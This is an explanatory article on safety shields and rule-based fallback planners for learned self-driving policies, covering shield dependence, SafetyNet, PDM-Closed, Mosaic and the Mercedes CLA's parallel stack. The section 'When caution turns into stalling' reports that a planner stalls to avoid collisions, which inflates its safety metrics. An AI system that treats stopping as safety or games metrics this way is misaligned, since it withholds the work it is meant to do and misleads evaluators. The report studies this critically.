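A policy trained under a shield can come to depend on it, because the policy may earn the same reward whether or not the shield has to correct it. This dependence goes unnoticed while the shield is on, but switching the shield off in a simulator reveals it. When Krasowski and colleagues did this, their shield-trained agents crashed in about a quarter of scenarios.

Kuutti and colleagues found the opposite in 2021. Their "safety cages" set a minimum braking force based on time headway and TTC. At a headway of 1.2 seconds, for example, the car had to use at least 40 per cent of its braking power. During training, the policy lost 0.1 reward for each step in which it breached a cage. It had no collisions in training, compared with 30 for a policy trained without cages.

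They then tested every policy with the cages off, in 120 drives of up to five minutes. The two full-sized networks never crashed, and the cage-trained one kept a slightly longer minimum headway, 1.69 seconds against 1.53. Of two much smaller networks, the one trained without cages crashed in all 120 drives and the cage-trained one in none. This difference is far too large to be chance, but the cage-trained drives covered about 1,000 kilometres, so the true rate could still be about 3 collisions per 1,000 kilometres.

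The reward probably explains why this policy did not become dependent on the cage. It was highest at a headway of 2 seconds, and the headway cage acted only below 1.6 seconds, so the policy learned to keep its distance to earn more reward. Each breach also brought a penalty. The agents in the 2020 lane-change tests got no such penalty, because they could never choose an unsafe lane change. Following one car in a single lane is also easier than changing lanes.

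*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes both discarding a shield after training and keeping it while the agent operates. The quarter of scenarios that ended in crashes is a strong argument for keeping the shield, or at least for testing the policy without it before discarding it. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) offers a way to reduce the policy's dependence on a safety filter during training. It estimates the violations that would have happened without the filter and trains the policy to limit them, while the filter still prevents actual violations.

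Some dependence on the shield is acceptable if the shield always works. A builder can test what happens when it fails by switching it off for one second at random moments, or by delaying its response by half a second. The log should record every action the shield rejects. If rejections rise during training while collisions stay at zero, the policy is depending more on the shield to avoid collisions.

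### Faults and their signs

| Sign in the test results | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many activations but no fewer crashes | The trigger fires in harmless scenes, or misses the kind of crash that occurs | Sort crashes into front, side and rear |
| Crashes while the backup drives | The takeover came too late, or the backup ignores other lanes | Compare the gap at takeover with the distance needed to stop |
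| Crashes just after hand-back | The danger had only paused | Replay the scene with a later hand-back |
| Rapid switching | Takeover and hand-back use the same threshold, or the sensors are noisy | Repeat the scene with perfect measurements |
| Long waits behind slow vehicles | The backup cannot overtake, or never meets the hand-back condition | Compare the gap it settles at with the gap required for hand-back |
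| No activations in dangerous scenes | The check has switched itself off | Look for inputs outside the expected range |
| More crashes with the shield off after retraining | The policy has come to depend on the shield | Count rejected actions during training |

Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator sometimes produced speeds slightly outside the permitted range. This would have silently disabled one of their shields, so they widened the limits it accepted.

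The test should record how long the car stays behind a slower vehicle when the next lane is free, as well as collisions, because a collision count alone misses long waits. Zhang and colleagues placed a car behind two slow vehicles that it could pass only by first dropping back. Neither a standard reinforcement-learning policy nor a simple rule-based driver ever collided, so a collision count would have rated them equally. But the reinforcement-learning policy never got past and averaged 10.5 m/s, while the rule-based driver got past every time and averaged 11.5 m/s.

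## Rule-based fallbacks on city streets and in production cars

IDM takes only the leader into account, which is usually the vehicle that matters most on a highway. At a junction, the danger often comes from the side, and a crossing car becomes a leader only once it is already in the way. Pedestrians are harder still, because a parked van can hide them completely. An IDM car travelling at 50 km/h does not slow down for a van parked beside its lane. If a child steps out from behind the van 10 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it hits the child at about 43 km/h. It could have stopped in time only from 33 km/h or less. Once the child appears, no backup can make up for the excess speed, so the shield has to slow the car beforehand. The city shield by Haritz and colleagues did this by assuming that a car waits behind every blocked view.

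MOBIL does not account for the car's route. It picks the lane that allows better acceleration, so a car that must turn left in 200 metres will stay out of the left lane if traffic is queued there. A developer can add a bonus for the lane on the route, but MOBIL still cannot steer around a parked car within a lane or move into the oncoming lane to pass one.

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, tested IDM and MOBIL on interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios they made by adding obstacles, pedestrians or new destinations to recordings from the city-driving benchmark nuPlan. In the 30 scenarios that require lane changes, IDM alone never collided but never reached the correct lane. IDM and MOBIL together reached it in 52 per cent of them, but avoided collisions in only 80 per cent. Some crashes happened because the steering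 controller swung back and forth during the merge. In others, MOBIL's lane change depended on a car behind braking, but the car didn't brake in time because some simulated drivers reacted only once the ego vehicle was fully in their lane.

Both versions scored 31 out of 100 over all 80 scenarios. Adding MOBIL raised the score by 21 points at construction zones and by about 10 in both light and dense traffic, but lowered it by 40 in medium traffic. There were only ten scenarios of each type, so a couple of crashes can produce a swing of that size. Neither version got past an accident site or overtook a parked car.

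### Keeping IDM but replacing MOBIL

City planners that build on IDM tend to keep it for speed and take the lane from a map. The best-known example is PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, developed on nuPlan. Several times a second, it does the following:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination and takes their centre line.
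2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five desired speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit), each on the centre line and 1 metre to either side.
4. It simulates each candidate for 4 seconds, including the errors the steering controller will make.
5. It scores the candidates on traffic rules, progress and comfort, and drives the best one. If even that one leads to a collision within 2 seconds, it brakes instead.

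The five speeds solve a problem that any IDM backup will face. Dauner and colleagues found that a single desired speed made the car too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others. The sideways shifts let the car pass a van that sticks out a little into its lane. If the van blocks the whole lane, PDM-Closed stops behind it and stays there, because it cannot change lanes. Dauner and colleagues left lane changes out because attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between lanes.

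nuPlan draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and its usual test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 there and plain IDM scored 77. Without the sideways shifts it scored 89, with a single speed 88, and without the forecasts 86, so no one part explains the gain.

Some of that 92 comes from the planner's scoring function, which closely resembles nuPlan's own. The planner also gets exact positions and a detailed map. On interPlan its score fell to 42, and with jaywalking pedestrians it scored 48, below plain IDM's 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute the pedestrian result to how far ahead the planner checks its speed, which they give as 2 seconds. In two scenarios, a crash was already unavoidable when the pedestrian came within that range. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at speed when it should have stopped and waited.

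### SafetyNet in San Francisco

PDM-Closed has only driven in simulation. An earlier rule-based fallback supervised a learned planner on public roads. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, worked at Toyota's self-driving division and trained a network to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based layer then checked every path the network planned, and rejected it if it failed on any of these counts:

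- **Physics and comfort:** acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or steering beyond set limits
- **Law:** running a red light or stop sign, ignoring right of way, or leaving the road
- **Collision:** overlap with the predicted position of another road user, or too short a distance, TTC or time headway

The layer then generated its own candidate plans, which kept a speed, kept a distance or stopped, and ran them through the same checks. Of the candidates that passed, the car drove the one closest to the network's plan. This is projection, whereas an IDM backup replaces the plan outright.

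Vitelli and colleagues ran the same network with and without the layer in simulation:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Driving counted as passive when the car was more than 5 m/s slower than the recorded human and had fallen behind. Such events became 30 per cent more frequent, from one every 4.7 miles to one every 3.6. This suggests that the layer slowed the car, but we can't calculate by how much without knowing how long each event lasted. The fall in uncomfortable braking is more surprising, because a fallback usually adds hard braking. Here the network's driving was rough, and the layer rejected its jerkiest plans.

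The layer did not catch every failure. In one simulated case, the network had already brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Every plan up to that moment had passed the checks because they set no minimum distance from the line.

The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues do not give the number of activations, but there would have been about 140 an hour if each lasted 2 seconds, or about 28 if each lasted 10 seconds. The distance is far too short to confirm the simulated collision rate. At that rate, 150 miles with the layer would produce 0.7 collisions on average, so a drive without one would not be surprising.

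Those results are from 2021, and learned planners have improved a great deal since. The rate of 7.9 per cent depended as much on that network as on the checks.

### Mosaic: two planners and a brake

SafetyNet treats the learned planner as the driver and the rules as its supervisor. Mosaic gives up that ranking. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, run PDM-Closed beside FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some rule-based selection added, and let both propose a path at every step. A shared verifier rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within 2 seconds. If both survive, the car takes the one with the lower cost, which is the negative of this score:

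- score = safety × progress gate × weighted average of TTC, progress and comfort

All the parts lie between 0 and 1. Safety drops to zero if the car would leave the road completely or drive far against the traffic, and the progress gate lowers the score of plans that barely move. In the average, TTC has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. Suppose one plan waits behind a parked car and scores 1 for TTC, 0.6 for progress and 1 for comfort. Another passes the parked car and scores 0.7, 1 and 1. The averages are 0.857 and 0.850, so the car waits.

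If both paths are rejected, the car brakes in a straight line at 8.0 m/s². Both planners originally had their own emergency brake, set at 4.05 m/s². Le Large and colleagues raised the rate because 4.05 m/s² is nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking, which makes little sense as a limit in an emergency.

The arithmetic supports them. A car that foresees hitting a stationary obstacle in 2 seconds has 2v metres left, where v is its speed, and needs v²/(2 × braking) to stop. With half a second of delay, it can stop only if

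- v ≤ 3 × braking

The highest safe speed is 12 m/s (44 km/h) with braking at 4.05 m/s², and 24 m/s with braking at 8.0 m/s². Speeds in nuPlan reach about 15 m/s.

| Planner | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| IDM and MOBIL | – | 75 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive* | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

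The row for IDM and MOBIL comes from Hallgarten and colleagues, the others from Le Large and colleagues.

Mosaic's collision record does not depend on having two planners. In reactive nuPlan traffic, each original planner caused 25 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. With the shared verifier and stronger brake, PDM-Closed alone caused 17, FlowDrive* alone 15, and the two together 16. When Le Large and colleagues removed the verifier and kept both planners, the count rose to 40. The original planners checked for collisions only below 5 m/s, while the new verifier works at every speed. Because the team changed the check and the brake together, the harder braking's contribution is unclear from these figures. The count also leaves out most crashes from behind, which harder braking could make more common.

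The second planner helps the car make progress because one planner often has a way through where the other is stuck. On interPlan's accident sites, for example, each planner scores zero alone and Mosaic scores 29.8, although that result comes from only ten scenarios.

Having a second planner also avoids most emergency stops. At least one of the two planners failed the check on 0.70 per cent of steps, and both failed on 0.12 per cent (197 of 166,806), so in about five cases out of six the other planner had a usable path and the car did not have to brake. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner in Mosaic, drove on 28.8 per cent of steps because its path scored higher, so the 0.12 per cent covers only the steps on which Mosaic needed the brake as a backup.

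The emergency stop does not have to pass the verifier because there is no further fallback after it. *AutoAgent0*, a driving system from October 2026, also brakes without verification if no path passes the check, so the stop lacks the assurance of a checked path. The car returns to its normal planner only when a recovery manoeuvre has finished and the planner's new proposal passes the check.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) pairs a driving model based on a language model with a supervisor whose backup cuts speed by 40 per cent and disables lane changes. The backup never activated on the paper's benchmark, so all of the supervisor's measured effect came from permanent limits on steering and throttle. A table comparing only the results with and without the supervisor would have made the backup appear to contribute to that effect.

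### When caution turns into stalling

An easy way to avoid collisions in city driving is to stop moving. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*. Their method takes the path from a trained planner and looks for better ones nearby. It penalises paths that come close to other road users and rewards paths that get further along the route. A separate check then discards any candidate that comes within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position during the next 3 seconds. If no candidates remain, the car follows the centre of its route at the speed it had when the backup took over.

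That backup would be unsafe on its own because it doesn't slow down, so a forward radar sets a speed limit based on the distance to whatever the car is approaching. At 20 metres, the limit is about 10.5 m/s. The radar does not depend on the learned planner's perception, so it can detect an obstacle the planner has missed.

On 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, the method cut collisions from 117 to 97 and raised average route completion from 56 to 72 per cent. On the first 36 routes, Hu and colleagues removed parts of it:

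| Version | Route completion | Routes finished | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.2% | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the reward for progress | 57.6% | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without the separate collision check | 74.4% | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |

Without the reward for progress, the car's average speed fell by a third, from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s. Collisions per kilometre fell by three-quarters, so the car did not have fewer collisions only because it covered less distance. But Hu and colleagues warn against reading this as safer driving, because a stalled car may never reach the part of the route where a conflict would occur. For example, if a cyclist crosses near the end of a route and the car stops halfway, the distance it drove counts as collision-free even though it never met the cyclist.

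The separate collision check looks much better. Removing it raised collisions from 10 to 17 but changed the distance driven by no more than 0.2 per cent. A shield that rejects particular paths can therefore prevent crashes with very little loss of progress, though this result comes from low speeds and only 36 routes.

Even a good check can reject too many paths if it has to cover too many possibilities. Hu and colleagues tested candidate paths against the most likely movement of each road user. When they covered every movement with a probability of at least 10 per cent, the share of moments with no acceptable path doubled from 11.2 to 22.6 per cent, and they kept the narrower check.

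Starting from rest is a problem that highway shields rarely meet. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, put simple safeguards around a camera-based planner, including one that holds a stationary car until the vehicle ahead moves off. In 3,625 five-second scenes, the safeguards reduced the number with a collision or a departure from the road from 103 to 90. The average score, which depends on progress, also fell, from 0.936 to 0.924, because cars stood still after the human driver in the recording had left. (On the hidden test set of the competition they entered, the same safeguards raised the score from 0.921 to 0.971, so the loss depends on the mix of scenes.)

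They recovered the lost progress with better rules for releasing the car. If a detector finds at least 8 metres of free road, the car may creep forward by up to 3.5 metres. In 541 scenes that began at a standstill, this raised the average score from 0.539 to 0.686 and caused no additional crashes or road departures. It also cut the number of scenes in which a replayed car hit the waiting car from behind from 76 to 39. The replayed cars could not brake, which exaggerates the danger, but standing still in moving traffic can still be dangerous.

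Shu and colleagues also found that a safeguard is limited when it relies on the same perception as the planner. One safeguard moved the planned path away from anything the planner's map marked as off the road. It acted in only 27 of 113 road departures, because in most of the others the map showed road where there was none. Retraining the part of the network that draws the path worked much better, and the full system had 45 bad scenes.

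### Is the backup the worse driver?

Learned policies have not always outperformed rule-based backups on city benchmarks, although shield designers usually assume that the learned policy is the better driver and the backup the safer one. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that plain IDM, then more than twenty years old, beat every learned planner they tested on nuPlan. *CaRL*'s learned planner now scores more than 90 in reactive traffic, against 77 for IDM, but IDM is a weak baseline for rule-based driving.

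In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods and substituted them for the learned planner inside UniAD, a network that drives from camera images. Everything else stayed the same, including UniAD's imperfect perception. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds cars that stand still, cross the ego vehicle's path or drive towards it.

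Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. The best textbook planner searches for a drivable path around obstacles, then optimises steering and speed along it. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the textbook planner hit it in 13.

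Lower speed alone does not explain the textbook planner's advantage over UniAD's planner. The textbook planner starts more gently, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's. But its advantage was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed, and was only 4.0 points where it was much slower. Caution explains more of the other fifteen planners' results. All sixteen collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also got further along the route.

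The result does not hold for every learned planner. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Look also did not test IDM or MOBIL. When another car steered straight at the ego vehicle, the textbook planner had no advantage, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. In some of those scenes, only the learned planner, which drove faster, escaped.

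UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner finished the route using the same perception. A shield that switched to the textbook planner early in those 31 runs would have improved both safety and progress. In another 131 of the 182, the textbook planner also hit a car, so switching would probably have helped much less.

### The two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

A similar pairing is meant for a production car, the new Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA, which developed the car's DRIVE AV software with Mercedes-Benz, says that an end-to-end AI system does the core driving, with a "parallel classical safety stack" beside it. "End-to-end" means that one learned system covers everything from the cameras to the driving. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the second stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. If its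 sensing really is separate, it could catch an object that the learned driver misses, which the safeguards by Shu and colleagues often could not do.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the clearest account of the trigger in January 2026. According to TechInformed, he said that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when the car is not very confident in a situation. This sounds like the confidence-based triggers that DCARL used on an experimental car, but Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence.

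The CLA has a third backup, its human driver. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, calls the CLA "a very sophisticated level two system". At level two, a person has to watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. So if the CLA proves safe in use, its record will reflect the two stacks and an attentive driver together.

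Independent bodies have assessed parts of this system. Kani reports that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-test programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. The rating covers crash protection and features such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. He also says that TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process and that TÜV Rheinland completed a safety assessment of DRIVE AV under United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. None of these assessments measures how well the classical stack backs up the learned driver.

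NVIDIA gives no activation rate for the classical stack in either announcement and does not compare the car's speed with that stack on and off. It also does not name the stack's rules, so the CLA is not evidence for or against IDM. The 7.9 per cent from San Francisco is the only fallback rate from public roads among the systems described here, and it comes from a research car with a planner trained in 2021.

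Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has been more open about the gap a car should keep. Three of its researchers proposed RSS in 2017, and anyone can use their formula to calculate the required gap. The formula alone doesn't show how often a car has to brake to keep that gap.
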